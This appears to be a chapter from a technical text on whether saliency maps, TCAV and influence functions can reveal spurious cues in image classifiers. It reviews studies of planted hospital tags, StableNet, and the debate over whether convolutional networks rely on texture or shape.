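A developer who suspects that a network relies on a hospital tag can compare maps for images with and without it. Discovering a cue that nobody has thought of is harder. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this problem by adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They used photographs of dogs, X-rays of knees, and X-rays of hands, from which a network estimates bone age.

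To check whether each network had learned the cue, the study added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. A network counted as flawed if more than 85% of these images moved to the class associated with the cue, and as sound if fewer than 10% did for every cue and class. The study therefore had a known answer for each network, unlike an audit of a real product.

Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM to measure the similarity of maps. They treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for the input gradient with the hospital tag. The ideal map for a flawed network highlights only the tag.

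| Comparison | Bone age | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed network's map and the ideal map, tagged images | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Sound network's map and the same ideal map, tagged images | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Flawed and sound networks' maps, images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

On tagged images, the flawed networks' maps highlighted the tag, but the sound networks' maps also did so to a considerable extent. On the dog photographs, the sound network's map was closer than the flawed network's map to the ideal map for a flawed network. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could wrongly conclude that a sound network relied on it. Guided Backprop matched the ideal map best on all three tasks, scoring 0.76 to 0.88, but it also gave the most false alarms.

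The last row of the table represents a developer who has only images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown cue. But the similarity between the flawed and sound networks' maps was 0.32 to 0.42, which is mostly weak by their own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. This difference would help the developer little in practice, because they would have no sound network for comparison, and an unusual map of an untagged hand wouldn't lead them to suspect a hospital tag. With the blurred background, all the saliency methods they tested had difficulty even when the user knew what to look for.

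Two other kinds of explanation had similar limits. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user supplies. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and gave fewer false alarms than the maps. It missed the blur, and its scores for ordinary medical concepts did not reveal that something else was wrong. Influence functions rank the training images that most affected a prediction. For flawed networks, more of the top-ranked images contained the cue, but the user had to start from a test image that also contained it.

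In a final experiment, 200 people used explanations to decide whether to recommend a dog classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median recommendation, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Flawed network, no warning | Flawed network, warning |
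|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no explanation led participants to reject the flawed network, though SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, so they may have made people more cautious. With a warning, only TCAV brought the median below the middle of the scale. Influence functions produced the same median for sound and flawed networks.

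The results concern images and three families of explanation, and Adebayo and colleagues note that other methods exist. In a 2020 study, the same group found that some saliency methods could detect a cue the researchers already knew about. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic about unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation detect them. Adebayo and colleagues recommend a narrower use of saliency maps, in which someone who suspects a visible cue makes maps for images that contain it and for the class it is supposed to favour. Given the false alarms, it is also worth adding the cue to other images and counting how many change class, as the researchers did when they sorted the networks.

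### Maps as evidence in research on generalisation

Papers on domain generalisation, which aims to train networks that work on unfamiliar kinds of data, sometimes present maps as evidence that a method has removed a spurious correlation. *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) introduces StableNet, which weights the training images to make the network's features as independent as possible.

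Suppose 90 training images show dogs in water, 10 show dogs on grass, 10 show cats in water and 90 show cats on grass. If each image in the two large groups has a weight of 5/9 and each image in the two small groups has a weight of 5, then each group has a total weight of 50, and water no longer helps predict whether an image shows a dog. StableNet has no labels for water or grass, so it searches for image weights that reduce the statistical dependence between every pair of features.

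StableNet improved accuracy on several collections with unfamiliar domains. On NICO, a collection of objects photographed in different contexts, accuracy rose from 51.7% for an ordinary ResNet-18 to 59.8%. Zhang and colleagues also show saliency maps from networks trained mostly on dogs in water. The ordinary network's maps highlight both the dog and the water, while StableNet's highlight mainly the dog. They used smoothed gradients for the maps because the randomisation tests of 2018 had indicated that smoothed gradients depend on the trained weights.

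The accuracy figures are evidence that the method works, whatever the maps look like. The maps add an explanation of why it works, but only weak evidence for that explanation. They are selected pictures with no score over the whole test set, and passing a randomisation test doesn't show that a map is faithful. Viviano and colleagues' results also show that accuracy under a shift can rise while the maps get worse. One could support the explanation by replacing the water with grass in many randomly chosen photographs and comparing how much each network's scores change.

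Idowu and Almasoud (2023), in *Uncertainty in AI*, rely even more heavily on maps. They gave ResNet-50 five unusual pictures, four of them made by an image generator, and it classified four correctly. After they rotated or filtered the pictures, it got all five wrong. They used SmoothGrad maps to suggest why. In one map, the network seemed to respond to a chainsaw's engine and not its blade, which they took as the reason it classified the chainsaw as a padlock. For a snail in a graduation cap, which it classified as a rhinoceros beetle, they suggest that it mistook the edge of the cap for a horn or a leg.

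These explanations are plausible, but the researchers knew the network's wrong answers before they interpreted the maps. Someone looking for a beetle could see part of one in almost any highlighted edge. If the explanation is right, removing the cap should change the network's answer from beetle back to snail, but Idowu and Almasoud report no such test. Even a well-controlled comparison of maps under a domain shift, such as Florez-Zela's study of pedestrian detection, may measure only how faithful the maps are, not whether they predict the network's errors.

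### Texture, shape and the choice of test images

A description of what networks in general detect can also depend on the images used to test it. In 2019, Geirhos and co-authors reported that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture, while people rely mainly on shape. They showed networks pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair, and the networks tended to choose the class that matched the texture. The finding led many researchers to look for ways to make networks rely more on shape.

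In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the combined pictures favoured this result. The textures still carried colours and parts of outlines. They covered the background as well as the object, which gave the texture class a larger share of the picture. Human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have steered them towards shape.

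A network that chooses texture over shape when the two conflict may not need texture to classify ordinary images. Suppose a network computes a score of $3t + 2s$ for each class, where $t$ is 1 if the class's texture is present, $s$ is 1 if its shape is present, and each is 0 otherwise. For a boat with the texture of a chair, the chair scores 3 and the boat 2, so the network always follows texture when the two cues conflict. But if we remove the texture from an ordinary picture of a boat, the boat scores 2 and every other class scores 0, so the network still classifies it correctly.

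Burgert and colleagues therefore suppressed one kind of cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 16 broad categories. They suppressed texture by smoothing fine detail while keeping strong edges. They suppressed overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original photographs.

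| Viewer | Texture suppressed | Overall shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | – | – | 62% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | – | – | 65% |
| People | – | – | 76% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training lost far more accuracy without local shape than without texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training can greatly reduce this reliance. But the recent designs ConvMixer and EfficientNet still depended heavily on local shape.

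This test has weaknesses too. By the researchers' own measure, the smoothing left about half of the texture, so 80% may overstate how well the network does without texture. Cutting a picture into 36 pieces and shuffling them also creates a grid of false edges that no training photograph contains. As with deleted pixels, these unfamiliar edges could cause some of the loss. Modern training alters images more strongly, which might help a network tolerate such changes without changing the features it uses on ordinary photographs.

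The experiment with combined pictures is a better guide to how a network will handle a familiar texture on the wrong object, while the experiment that suppresses cues is a better guide to how it will handle data in which a cue is missing, for example because a camera blurs fine detail. Burgert and colleagues also cite earlier work in which neither a texture bias nor a shape bias reliably predicted how well a network generalised.

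The description may not apply to other fields either. Burgert and colleagues ran their test on networks trained on other kinds of images. Medical networks relied most on colour, and networks for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture than ordinary image classifiers did. Someone who expected a tissue classifier to depend on shape, because ImageNet classifiers do, could overlook its sensitivity to a change of stain.
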